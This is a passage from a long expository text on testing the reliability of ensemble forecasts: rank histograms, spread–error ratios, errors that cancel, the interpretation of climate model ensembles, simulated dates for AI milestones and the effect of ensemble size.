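The rank histogram pools all forecasts, whereas a reliability diagram groups them by the probability they gave to some event. If the ensemble is reliable, frost should occur on about 20% of the days when 10 of 50 members predict it. The diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability for each group, so a reliable ensemble's points lie near the diagonal. With 200 independent days in the 20% group, the standard error is just under 3 percentage points, so an observed frequency of 17% or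 24% could easily arise by chance.

Points below the diagonal mean the event happens less often than forecast. A curve flatter than the diagonal is a sign of overconfidence, because events forecast at 90% happen less often than that and events forecast at 10% happen more often. A small ensemble's curve is somewhat flattened even if the ensemble is reliable, because the share of its members with frost is a noisy estimate of the probability.

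Each diagram covers only one event. An ensemble could give good probabilities for temperatures above average but poor ones for temperatures above 35°C, so testers need several diagrams. Those for extreme events have few cases in each group.

### Errors in the observations

The outcome in all these tests is usually a measurement with its own error. The members don't include that error, so the measured outcome falls outside the ensemble too often. Suppose 50 members have a variance of 1 and the ensemble is reliable for the true temperature. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean against the truth is 1.02. If the thermometer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared error against the measurements is 1.27, and the spread–skill ratio drops to 0.90.

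Testers who know the size of the measurement error can subtract its variance from the squared error. For a rank histogram, they can add random errors of the same size to the members before sorting.

The size of the error is often uncertain, partly because a forecast and a measurement may not refer to quite the same thing. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), for example, compares ECMWF's wind forecasts at the nearest model grid point with ten-minute averages measured at 9,246 stations. Using a gridded analysis as the outcome avoids this mismatch, but the analysis has errors too, and they may resemble those of the forecasts made from it.

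### Hamill's three biased forecasters

A reliable ensemble will pass these tests, apart from chance failures, but an unreliable one can pass some of them too. Hamill showed this for the rank histogram in 2001, and Gneiting and colleagues gave a numerical version of his example. Each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean μ is drawn that day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A head forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecast distribution is centred on μ + ½ and the second's on μ − ½, both with the correct variance. The third student's has the correct centre but a variance of 1.69.

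The histogram is almost perfectly flat even though every forecast is wrong. The outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 22% of the time for the student whose forecasts are too high, 4% for the one whose forecasts are too low and 5% for the one whose forecasts are too wide. The average is 10.1%, close to the 10% expected in a flat histogram. The cumulative share of outcomes never differs from that of a flat histogram by more than 0.32 percentage points, a difference that would take many thousands of forecasts to detect.

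Pooling only the two biased students' forecasts would give a U-shaped histogram, which most users would read as a lack of spread. Hamill warned against this reading, since biases that change sign with the situation can also produce a U. Hamill also showed that histograms for single variables can be flat even when the dependence between places is wrong, an error that takes other tests to detect.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases of this kind and also tried a forecaster who ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day. The histogram was again flat, so it can't distinguish that forecaster from one who knows μ.

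### Three conditions and a way for errors to cancel

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, explain why the spread–error comparison has a similar weakness. Both work at Environment and Climate Change Canada, which runs the country's weather service. They consider one place and one lead time over a whole record of forecasts, and assume that the members are exchangeable with one another. For the outcome to be exchangeable with them, at least as far as means, variances and covariances are concerned, three conditions must hold:

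1. Each member has the same long-run mean as the outcome.
2. Each member has the same long-run variance as the outcome.
3. Two members have the same covariance with each other as a member has with the outcome.

If the members and the outcome are jointly normal, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for exchangeability. For other distributions they are still necessary, but they don't test the distribution's shape.

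Let Δμ be the members' mean minus the outcome's, Δσ² the members' variance minus the outcome's, and ΔC the covariance between members minus the covariance between a member and the outcome. Dirkson and Buehner show that the average member variance, multiplied by (M + 1)/M, exceeds the squared error of the ensemble mean by an expected amount of

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔC.

This expression is zero if all three conditions hold, but also whenever its three terms cancel. Careful testers remove the average bias, which eliminates the first term, but Δσ² can still cancel 2ΔC.

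Suppose an ensemble has unlimited members, so there is no sampling error. The outcome and every member have a mean of 0. The outcome has a variance of 1, and each member has a variance of 1.2. The covariance is 0.6 between any two members and 0.5 between any member and the outcome.

- The members' variance around their mean is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.
- The ensemble mean has a variance of 0.6, so its expected squared error is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

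Spread and error agree exactly, even though the second and third conditions both fail. If all the quantities are jointly normal, the rank histogram is also exactly flat, because the outcome's difference from the ensemble mean then has the same distribution as a member's, which is normal with a variance of 0.6.

The ensemble is biased when its mean is far from average. On a day when the mean is 1.5, the members are centred on 1.5 with a variance of 0.6, but the outcome is centred on 1.5 × 0.5/0.6 = 1.25 with a variance of 0.58. The ensemble gives a 26% chance of a value above 2, and the true chance is 16%. On days when the ensemble mean is −1.5, the members are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the pooled record. Over all days, the ensemble gives values above 2 an average probability of 3.4%, but they occur 2.3% of the time. A user who relied on this ensemble for heatwave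 warnings would get too many, even though it passes both tests.

Dirkson and Buehner simulated larger versions of this experiment, each with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. In one, the members had four times the outcome's variance. The spread–error comparison and the rank histogram both indicated a reliable ensemble, but about 21% of members exceeded the level that the outcome exceeds 5% of the time. In another, the members had 0.6 times the outcome's variance. Both tests again indicated reliability, but only 1.7% of members exceeded that level.

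They then varied the size of the errors over a wide range. Wherever Δσ² equalled 2ΔC, the spread–error comparison, the rank histogram and the reliability part of the CRPS detected no problem. Reliability diagrams detected it, but only for some events. For the event that the value exceeds the median, the diagram depended only on the correlations, so an ensemble with far too much long-run variance could still look reliable. Diagrams for higher thresholds showed the error.

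### Evidence from the Canadian ensemble

Dirkson and Buehner examined Canada's 20-member operational global ensemble to test whether real forecasts could have this structure. They used five-day forecasts of temperature at the 925-hectopascal level, roughly 750 metres above the sea, over North America from 12 July to 12 September. They treated the analysis from the Canadian service's separate deterministic system as the outcome.

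Over a large area of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied much more over the two months than the analysis did. The covariance between members was also too high, by about half as much, so the two excesses cancelled when the testers compared spread with error. Once they allowed for bias, the difference between spread and error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank histogram was roughly flat after they removed the average bias at each grid point. The ensemble still overestimated the probability of temperatures in the top 5%.

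The sample covers one summer, and successive days in it are not independent, so it is weak evidence about how common exact cancellation is. The study also found that the two errors usually have the same sign in other regions and for other variables. This is more worrying, because errors with the same sign at least partly cancel in the spread–error comparison.

The mistake can also lead forecasters to make an ensemble worse. Dirkson and Buehner revisit an example in which each member has twice the outcome's standard deviation, and members have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and with the outcome. The members' variance on a typical day is 0.4 and the squared error of their mean is 1. The rank histogram is U-shaped, so a forecaster might conclude that the ensemble needs more spread.

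Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to each member makes the histogram flat but leaves the squared error at 1. Halving every member's distance from the long-run mean instead cuts both the variance and the squared error to 0.1, and the ensemble becomes reliable. The correct remedy therefore reduces the spread of an ensemble that appeared to have too little. For this reason, Dirkson and Buehner argue that comparing spread with error is not enough to define "underdispersion", the usual term for too little spread. This seems right whenever the ensemble's long-run variance differs from the outcome's, but if the two match, a spread smaller than the error can safely be read as too little spread.

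### Checking the long-run distribution

One safeguard is to pool all the members over the whole record and compare their distribution with that of all the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues call agreement between these distributions *marginal calibration*. In a stable climate, marginal calibration means the forecasts have the same long-run climate as the observations.

Hamill's three students fail this check because their pooled forecasts have a variance of 2.40 and the outcomes have a variance of 2. The ensemble in the counterexample also fails, with a variance of 1.2 for the forecasts and 1 for the outcomes, but detecting a difference that small takes a fair amount of data. With 200 independent forecasts and unlimited members, the standard error of the difference between the two variances is about 0.09, so a difference of 0.2 would be barely detectable.

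The long-run check doesn't replace the others. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who always gets the sign wrong, centring the forecast on −μ when the truth is centred on μ. The long-run distribution of the forecasts matches that of the outcomes perfectly, but the forecasts are terrible, as the rank histogram shows at once. The spread–error comparison becomes much more informative when combined with the long-run check. If the means and the long-run variances agree, two of the three terms in Dirkson and Buehner's formula are zero, so spread equals error only if the covariances match.

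Dirkson and Buehner prefer to report the three errors separately for each place and lead time: the difference in means, the difference in variances, and the difference between the member–member and member–outcome correlations. A developer can then see whether the model's climate is wrong or its members resemble one another more than they resemble the outcome. Each statistic still averages over all the days in the record, so conditional errors that cancel in the average can go undetected.

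### Sorting cases before testing

Another safeguard is to divide the cases into groups before testing and require a flat histogram in each. In the counterexample, on days when the ensemble mean is 1.5, the outcome falls in the lower half of the ensemble 63% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Sorting Hamill's cases by spread separates the forecasts that are too wide, which have a domed histogram, from the biased forecasts, which have a U-shaped histogram.

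Grouping cases by the members' values, such as by the ensemble mean, needs care. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) studies such groups, assuming that the members are random draws. A high ensemble mean is then partly due to a warm day and partly due to draws that happened to be high, and only the warm day also raises the outcome.

Suppose an ensemble is perfectly reliable, the members and the outcome each have a long-run variance of 1, and every pair of them has a covariance of 0.6. If the ensemble has five members and their mean is 1.5, the outcome averages only 1.32. A tester might mistake this for the fault in the counterexample, where the outcome averages 1.25. With 50 members, the outcome averages 1.48 and the gap nearly disappears. Sorting forecasts by season or by the weather at the start of the forecast avoids the problem. A tester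 can also sort by a few members and calculate ranks using only the rest.

Sorting forecasts into groups by spread tests whether days with a wide ensemble are harder to predict. If they are, the average squared error should rise with the average member variance from one group to the next. An overall ratio of 1 doesn't establish this, because an ensemble with the same spread every day can also match the average error. A small ensemble makes the relation look flatter than it is, because some of the variation in its spread is due to chance. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) describes this bias and ways to correct it.

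Dividing the forecasts into finer groups reveals more but leaves fewer cases in each. This severely limits tests for extreme events, because two years of forecasts may include only a handful of days in the group a user cares about.

### Recent measurements

Operational physics-based ensembles come close to passing the spread–error test in the medium range. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread–skill ratio of ECMWF's ensemble, averaged over six variables including temperature, wind and pressure, was 1.24 one day ahead and then settled just above 1. For temperature two metres above the ground, the ratio was 1.97 one day ahead. These ratios used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes from observations and a model, as the outcome. Using ECMWF's operational analysis instead noticeably changed the short-range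 ratios, so part of the apparent excess over 1 depends on the choice of outcome.

In a presentation to ECMWF's users, Haiden (2026) describes the spread of five-day temperature forecasts as a useful predictor of day-to-day changes in their error.

Almeida and colleagues also tested their own machine-learned ensemble, which forecasts directly from observations without a separate analysis. They made 49 members by combining seven random perturbations of the network that estimates the starting state with seven dropout patterns in the network that steps forward in time. The average ratio was 1.03 on day 1, 0.95 on day 5 and 0.93 on day 10. In a reliable 49-member ensemble, 4% of outcomes would fall in the two outermost positions combined. The measured share was 3.1% to 5.5% on day 1 and 4.6% to 5.2% on day 10, depending on the variable.

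These figures come close to reliability, but the forecasts were less skilful than ECMWF's, with a CRPS 71% worse on day 1 and 9% to 17% worse on day 10. Despite the near-perfect ratio, the sources of spread were unbalanced. At the starting time the ratio was only 0.60, so the seven starting states were too alike. Dropout supplied 87% of the variance by day 1, and a further experiment suggested that some of this compensated for the missing uncertainty in the starting state. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) leaves that uncertainty out on purpose and generates all the spread within the forecasting model. A test against outcomes measures the total spread but does not show which source it came from.

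At individual weather stations, the machine-learned ensemble of Almeida and colleagues had slightly too little spread, with ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed. For temperature, 6% to 8% of outcomes fell in the outermost positions. They suggest adding randomness to the last network, which converts the gridded forecast into station values and currently has none. Measurement error would also lower the ratio.

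ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the centre's machine-learned ensemble beats its physics-based one on most medium-range scores for accuracy and reliability. Reliability is much poorer in some other applications. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.43 at every lead time for a 16-member ensemble that predicts storms over the next few hours from radar. For an unbiased, normally distributed quantity, the central 90% interval of such an ensemble would contain the outcome only about half the time. Rain is far from normally distributed, so the true figure may differ, but the members are clearly not draws from the right distribution. The ratio alone does not show that more spread would fix this.

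Some researchers measure coverage directly, by counting how often the true value falls inside intervals of various widths. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) did this for neural networks trained to imitate four simulated systems, including turbulent flow and a chemical reaction. Networks trained on the CRPS usually had better coverage than generative models that work on a compressed version of the data. Generative models that work on the full data did about as well as the CRPS-trained networks but needed much more computation per forecast.

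Coverage tests intervals that people use, and it can reveal errors even when the spread–skill ratio is 1. But like the rank histogram, it pools forecasts and depends on the outcome's position among the members. The ensemble in the counterexample has perfect coverage at every level, even though its intervals are too high on warm days and too low on cold ones.

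## Ensembles that have no record to test against

All these tests need a long series of past forecasts and their outcomes. No such series exists for the global temperature in 2100, or for the year in which AI systems first take over some kind of work. Forecasters build ensembles for these questions anyway, either by running several models or by running one model many times with parameter values chosen by judgement. If 12 of 20 climate models (60%) project less summer rain in a region by 2080, it is not obvious what the 60% is a probability of.

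### What a count of models measures

If 60% of 20 climate models project less rain for a region in the 2080s, then without further assumptions, 60% is only the chance that a model picked at random from the 20 does so. It becomes a probability about the region's rain if the real climate is exchangeable with the models. Nobody can check that assumption, because projections for the 2080s have no record of past outcomes to test against.

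The list also depends on which models research groups happened to have built and were able to run, so climate scientists call it an *ensemble of opportunity*. CMIP3, the collection of simulations behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had 23 models from 16 groups. Groups also share code and simplifying assumptions, so one mistake can appear in several members. If a group whose model dries the region submitted four near copies of it, the count would rise to 16 of 24, or 67%, without any new evidence about rainfall.

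Varying the parameters of a single model avoids this problem of membership but explores less of the uncertainty, because it changes the constants in the model's equations and leaves their form fixed. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about the constants from uncertainty about the form. Someone also still has to decide how far to vary the constants.

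*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that forecasters cannot, in practice, spread probability over all possible models and average their results. Nobody has defined the set of all possible climate models. Even with such a set, there is no natural way to spread probability over it, and the models that forecasters can run may not include a correct one.

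Dethier (2022), in *When is an ensemble like a sample?*, argues that a climate ensemble can sometimes be treated as a sample even though nobody draws climate models at random. Dethier's example is a physicist who uses a pendulum to measure the distance to the centre of the Earth. The physicist doesn't draw the readings from a real population, but may treat their errors as random draws if doing so gives roughly the right probabilities for the readings. On this view, a climate ensemble is like a sample when scientists know enough about how the models' results relate to the real climate.

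### The truth at the centre, or as one more model

Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, a talk that draws on their 2010 paper about CMIP3, compare two accounts of how the models relate to the truth. Let mᵢ be the result from model i and T the true value. In the *truth-centred* view, mᵢ = T + eᵢ, so each model's result is the truth plus an independent error. In the *statistically indistinguishable* view, mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e_T, with all the errors drawn from one distribution. The truth then scatters around the common centre M in the same way as the models, like one more member of the ensemble.

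If the errors have variance σ², the two views make different predictions.

| | Truth-centred | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error of one model | σ² | 2σ² |
| Expected squared error of the mean of n models | σ²/n | σ²(1 + 1/n) |
| Correlation between the errors of two models | 0 | 0.5 |

The choice between the indistinguishable and truth-centred views makes a large difference to users. Suppose 20 models project an average warming of 3.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, and three of them exceed 3.6°C. In the indistinguishable view, the probability of more than 3.6°C is about 16%, close to the share of members, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.8°C to 4.2°C. In the truth-centred view, the standard error of the mean is only 0.13°C, so the interval shrinks to 2.7°C to 3.3°C, and warming above 3.6°C is practically impossible even though three models project it.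 With 2,000 models the interval would be about 0.05°C wide, which is implausibly narrow for models that share assumptions.

The evidence from CMIP3 favours the indistinguishable view. Annan and Hargreaves show results from a 2010 study by Knutti and colleagues, in which averaging more models reduced the root-mean-square error against present-day observations until it levelled off at more than half its value for a single model. The indistinguishable view predicts a floor at about 71% of that value, while the truth-centred view predicts no floor. Annan calls the truth-centred view "theoretically implausible and observationally refuted" in his blog post on the 2010 paper, *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010).

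Annan and Hargreaves explain why the mean of the climate models can match observations better than almost any single model, as scientists had often found, even if the truth is not at the centre of the ensemble. The models' average squared error equals their squared spread around their mean plus the squared error of the mean, so the mean always does better than the models do on average. How often a single model beats the mean depends on the number of dimensions, meaning independent ways the models' maps can vary. If the truth is one more member of the ensemble, a given model beats the mean about 16% of the time with five dimensions and less than 0.2% of the time with 40. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that CMIP3's maps of temperature, rain and pressure have between three and eight.

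They also drew rank histograms, using locations where weather forecasters use dates, and concluded that CMIP3 fits the indistinguishable view fairly well. With so few independent dimensions, a roughly flat histogram is weak evidence. Modellers also knew the present climate when they built the models. A comparison with the last ice age, which Annan and Hargreaves count as out-of-sample data, is a better test, but the ice age was colder than the present and the projections are for a warmer climate.

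A short record of past forecasts helps less than one might expect. In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, Higgins, Du and Smith (2018) tested four imperfect models of a simple chaotic system, with nine members each. They used past forecasts to set the weights and the other quantities that turn members into probabilities. With 2,048 past forecasts, the results were stable. With 40, about as many as a seasonal forecaster has, the settings varied widely from one record to another. This often reduced skill by about one bit, so the forecast typically gave the actual outcome half the probability it could have. Models that should have received some weight often received little or none.

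### How a small error in the equations can mislead

Frigg and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, about whether an imperfect model can supply probabilities at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. If a model's equations are exactly right, a forecaster who is unsure of the starting state can run an ensemble of starting states and trust the resulting probabilities, even in a chaotic system.
2. Real models have *structural error*. Their equations differ in form from the true ones, so no choice of parameter values makes them right.
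3. Anyone who trusts such a model's probabilities is assuming that a model close to the truth gives probabilities close to the true ones, at every lead time.
4. In at least one simple system, this assumption is false.
5. Mathematical results suggest that it is false for nonlinear systems in general.
6. People who act on the wrong probabilities can lose heavily, and they cannot tell in advance which probabilities are wrong.

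Frigg and colleagues conclude that nonlinear models with small structural errors cannot provide probabilities fit for making decisions. They call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting state grows.

The simple system is a pond whose fish population, x, is measured as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model puts next week's population at 4x(1 − x). The true equation has an extra term that never changes the one-week forecast by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both equations from the same 1,024 starting populations. The two sets overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. In this system, small differences double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows in seven weeks to about 0.64, most of the possible range.

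They repeated the comparison with 2,048 different starting ensembles. After eight weeks the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

Frigg and colleagues found that even the four-week forecasts would lose money for a casino that used them to set odds on the fish population. In their simulation, nine gamblers each bet a tenth of their wealth on outcomes whose forecast probability fell within a fixed band, such as one-eighth to one-quarter. The gamblers had no information that the casino lacked, yet after 2,500 rounds seven of them had at least ten times their original money. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game with all 2,048 starting ensembles. It went bust within about 40 rounds every time.

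The fifth step relies on *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Most two-dimensional systems of a certain kind have this property, but in 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in more dimensions some systems have no stable system close to them. Frigg and colleagues therefore assume instability by default and ask modellers to prove otherwise. They acknowledge that they have a plausibility argument, but no rigorous proof, that instability leads to diverging probabilities.

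Their tentative remedy is to stop using the model's numbers as probabilities. A casino could treat every event as at least 20% likely, so if the model gave an event a 95% chance, the casino would use 95% for the event and 20% for its opposite. These numbers add up to more than 100%, so they are not probabilities, but a casino that used them stayed in business.

### Which steps the critics reject

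In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reject the inference from the pond to climate models, which they regard as an argument by analogy. The pond forecaster wants to know the population in a particular week, given its starting value. Climate projections describe how long-run averages shift as greenhouse gases increase, and scientists design them not to depend on the starting state. Frigg and colleagues' own pond experiment gives this objection some support, since the two sets of results looked alike again after 16 and 32 weeks. They replied that similar equations need not have similar long-run behaviour in general, and that a changing climate never settles into a fixed long-run distribution.

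Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, dispute the mathematics of the fifth step. A system fails to be structurally stable if, however small the permitted change, at least one nearby system behaves in a qualitatively different way. The other nearby systems may stay close forever, and the one that differs may differ only slightly. The solar system is structurally unstable in this sense, yet astronomers predict it very well. Smale's result also doesn't show how likely instability is. Similarly, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number on a line, yet a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. The usual definition of structural stability covers only maps that can run backwards, so it doesn't apply to the pond equation, in which populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

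Nabergall and colleagues also dispute what counts as a close model in the pond example. They prove that mixing a small enough amount of any function into a model keeps its one-step error as small as desired. Models that are close by this measure can therefore do almost anything, including staying near the original for ever, so it is no surprise that some diverge. They want evidence that the errors in real models resemble the one in the pond. Their point about the measure seems right, but the pond equations are also close by a stricter standard, because the slopes of the two curves never differ by more than 0.08, while the slope of the forecaster's curve runs from 4 to −4.

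In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail. They restate the claim as a conditional, that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle.

Weather forecasts suggest that the harm is not inevitable. ECMWF's equations are imperfect, yet its ensemble comes close to passing the spread–error test in the medium range, after years of tuning its random terms against outcomes. Nobody can tune a projection for 2080 that way, so much of the dispute is about which side has the burden of proof. The precision of the forecast also matters, as Frigg and colleagues agree. They criticize, among other things, official UK projections that included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. Their argument is more worrying for a figure like that than for the average warming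 of the planet, where the replies of Winsberg and colleagues are more convincing.

### A range of possibilities

Some philosophers, including Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav, would keep the ensemble but not derive probabilities from it. They hold that a run in which the region dries out shows that drying is a real possibility but not how probable it is, so 12 dry runs out of 20 would be no more informative than one. Dethier (2023) argues against this position in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*.

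On this view, the ensemble's range is a lower bound on the uncertainty, because adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it. Defenders of the view accept that outcomes could fall outside the range. Even the lower bound needs some judgement, since one badly faulty model can stretch the range to include something impossible.

Dethier objects that this discards useful information. Climate models since the 1970s have predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well, so their results should narrow the beliefs of someone who began with no idea. Scientists also use models to estimate how much of the observed warming people have caused. They simulate the pattern of warming that each cause would produce, then find the mixture of patterns that best fits the observations. If those patterns are only possibilities, then the conclusion that greenhouse gases caused most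 of the warming is also only a possibility.

Both sides could accept a compromise in which scientists calculate with probabilities and issue coarser statements at the end. Dethier compares this to rounding a measurement only after the last step. The IPCC's 2007 report similarly gave a "likely" range of warming for each emissions scenario, based on simpler models and observations as well as the main ensemble. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, make the related point that decisions are more robust when they use the best estimate of a real-world quantity rather than one that is optimal only within an imperfect simulation. Some decisions need more than a range. A town choosing between a cheap sea wall and one twice as high has to give the higher water levels at least a rough weight.

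### Simulated dates for AI milestones

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, runs a simulation whose inputs depend heavily on judgement. Its outputs include the arrival date of an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters used "time horizons" to set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) this milestone would require. Time horizons are measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

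Each run draws a value for every uncertain input from a distribution the forecaster chose, then simulates AI progress forward in time to produce one trajectory with one arrival date for the milestone. The runs are independent and exchangeable by construction, and the forecaster can generate as many as they want. Nobody can test the ensemble's reliability, because the milestone will arrive at most once. If 30% of runs reach it by a given date, then 30% is the probability implied by the forecaster's beliefs about the inputs, provided that the model's equations are right.

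The project publishes its medians under individual forecasters' names, which suits this reading. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, about three months after the group released the model. Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. These shifts are far larger than any error from running too few simulations, though they are not a fault, since forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. The project's second-quarter update reported only slightly shorter timelines.

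The spread of the runs also leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. Every run of the original version tied the milestone to time horizons, so the spread could not include the chance that time horizons were the wrong guide. When the group released the model, Lifland used judgement to set a personal median later than the simulation's, allowing for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which it omits. More runs of the same equations could not have accounted for either.

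Forecasters can at least check these trajectories sooner than projections for 2080. Each run implies a path for AI progress over the next few months, so forecasters can give more weight to runs that match new measurements, as with the river gauge. A run that matches this year's data may still be wrong about later years, when the date it forecasts depends on how much AI systems speed up AI research.

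## What a limited number of members costs

Forecasters who simulate AI milestones can add runs with almost no extra computer time. Each member of a weather ensemble takes much more, so operational ensembles typically have between 30 and 65 members. Even if those members are drawn from the right distribution, a second set would give somewhat different probabilities. This *sampling error* is separate from any fault in the distribution, and a forecaster can calculate it without a record of past outcomes.

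### Errors in probabilities

If an event has probability p under the forecast distribution and the M members are independent draws from it, the share of members with the event has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). For a 10% probability of frost and an ensemble of 50, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. About a quarter of such ensembles would have fewer than three or more than seven members with frost. Halving the standard error requires four times as many members.

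| Members | Standard error of a 10% probability | Chance that a 1% event occurs in no member | Chance that the outcome falls outside the members' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 points | 95.1% | 33% |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 81.8% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 60.5% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 36.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 7,424 | 0.3 points | practically zero | 0.03% |

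The last column assumes a reliable ensemble. Two of the outcome's M + 1 equally likely positions lie outside the members' range, so the outcome falls outside it with probability 2/(M + 1). In the river example, with five members, the flow would fall outside the range on an average of one day in three, even with a reliable ensemble.

Sampling error is largest, relative to the probability being estimated, for rare events. With 50 members, the standard error of a 1% probability is 1.4 points, which is more than the probability itself. Estimating it to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 members. This matters to people who can protect themselves cheaply. A grower who can cover a crop for 1% of its value should do so whenever the probability of frost is above 1%. If the probability is 3%, there is still a 22% chance that none of the 50 members will show frost, and the grower will then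 leave the crop uncovered. Leutbecher points out in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that users like this have particular reason to want more members.

### Errors in means and quantiles

The members' mean is easier to estimate. Its standard error is the distribution's standard deviation divided by √M, or 14% of the standard deviation with 50 members. *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (LMU Munich, 2022) reports tests on a 1,000-member weather ensemble in which temperatures were close to normally distributed, rain was highly skewed, and humidity followed a mixture distribution. The error in the mean shrank in proportion to 1/√M for every variable, even with fewer than ten members.

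The standard error of a quantile also depends on how sparse the members are around it. For the quantile at level q, it is approximately √(q(1 − q)/M) divided by the density at that quantile. With 50 members from a normal distribution, this gives 18% of the standard deviation for the median and 24% for the 90% quantile. The formula is unreliable for the 99% quantile, because in most sets of 50 no member exceeds it.

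All these figures assume independent members. If the members share an error, part of the uncertainty remains however many of them there are.

### Weighted members

When members have weights that add up to 1, the variance of the weighted share is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. The standard error therefore depends on one divided by that sum, which statisticians call the *effective number* of members. It was 3.6 for the weighted river ensemble.

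Suppose a new observation leads a forecaster to split 70% of the total weight equally among ten of 50 members and the rest equally among the other 40. The effective number of members is then 19.5, and the standard error of a 10% probability rises from 4.2 percentage points to 6.8. By this measure, the reweighting is worthwhile if it corrects an error of more than about 5 points.

The calculation treats the weights as fixed in advance. If they depend on the members' values, as they do when a forecaster weights each member by comparing it with a gauge reading, the effective number is only a rough guide. The calculation applies to averages and probabilities, and is of little use for judging how well the members cover the extremes.

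### An ensemble of 7,424 members

Physics-based models take too much computing to run thousands of times, but neural networks have made very large ensembles practical. In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) trained 29 copies of a network from scratch and started each from 256 perturbed states. This gave 7,424 members, each running 15 days ahead, for every day of June, July and August 2023. The ensemble for one starting date took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors. Saving only 12 variables for the whole summer took about 2 petabytes.

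They chose the ensemble size with extremes in mind. In a normal distribution, the most extreme of about 7,000 draws lies, on average, four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five would take about a million draws.

To measure the effect of ensemble size, Mahesh and colleagues drew smaller ensembles at random from the full set and compared their estimates of the average land temperature ten days ahead. The mean had no noticeable bias with as few as 10 members, but the standard deviation needed about 200 and the 10% and 90% quantiles about 1,000. The 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles needed about 7,000 members when read directly from the sorted members, and 3,000 when estimated by fitting a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails. In smaller ensembles, the estimated quantiles were not extreme enough.

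These thresholds are strict because the study measured each bias against the sampling error of the full ensemble. For the 90% quantile of a normal distribution, that error is only 2% of the standard deviation. Few users need so much precision for a moderate quantile, so estimating a 90% quantile with 50 members can still be reasonable, despite the threshold of 1,000.

The study's 2024 preprint, *Huge Ensembles Part II*, shows how extra members affect a single forecast. Ten days before a hot day near Shreveport, Louisiana, in August 2023, 10 of 58 members predicted extreme heat, a probability of 17%. Drawing many new sets from those 58 members, with replacement, gave a 95% interval of 8.6% to 28%. In the full ensemble, 1,340 of the 7,424 members predicted extreme heat, a probability of 18%, and the interval was 17.1% to 18.9%. The estimate barely changed, but the narrower interval would let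 an emergency planner who acts at 25% rule out that probability, provided the model was sound.

Adding members doesn't correct errors in the model. The researchers also counted how often the observed temperature fell outside the ensemble, treating it as inside only if at least 95% of resampled ensembles contained it. Ten days ahead, slightly more than 1% of observed values fell outside. With a reliable ensemble, the figure would have been below 0.1%, because a value counts as inside if at least about three members lie beyond it on each side. Most of these failures must therefore come from errors in the predictive distribution, which sampling error hides in a smaller ensemble.

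When temperatures were above average, 3.5% of observed values exceeded the warmest member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The huge ensemble contained a warm enough member in most of those cases, but missed 0.32% of cases that ECMWF's ensemble caught. With a reliable 50-member ensemble, the outcome would exceed the warmest member about 2% of the time. Nearly all of those cases would be warm, so the rate among warm cases would be up to about 4%. ECMWF's 3.5% is therefore roughly what an ensemble of its size would produce, and is not evidence of a fault.

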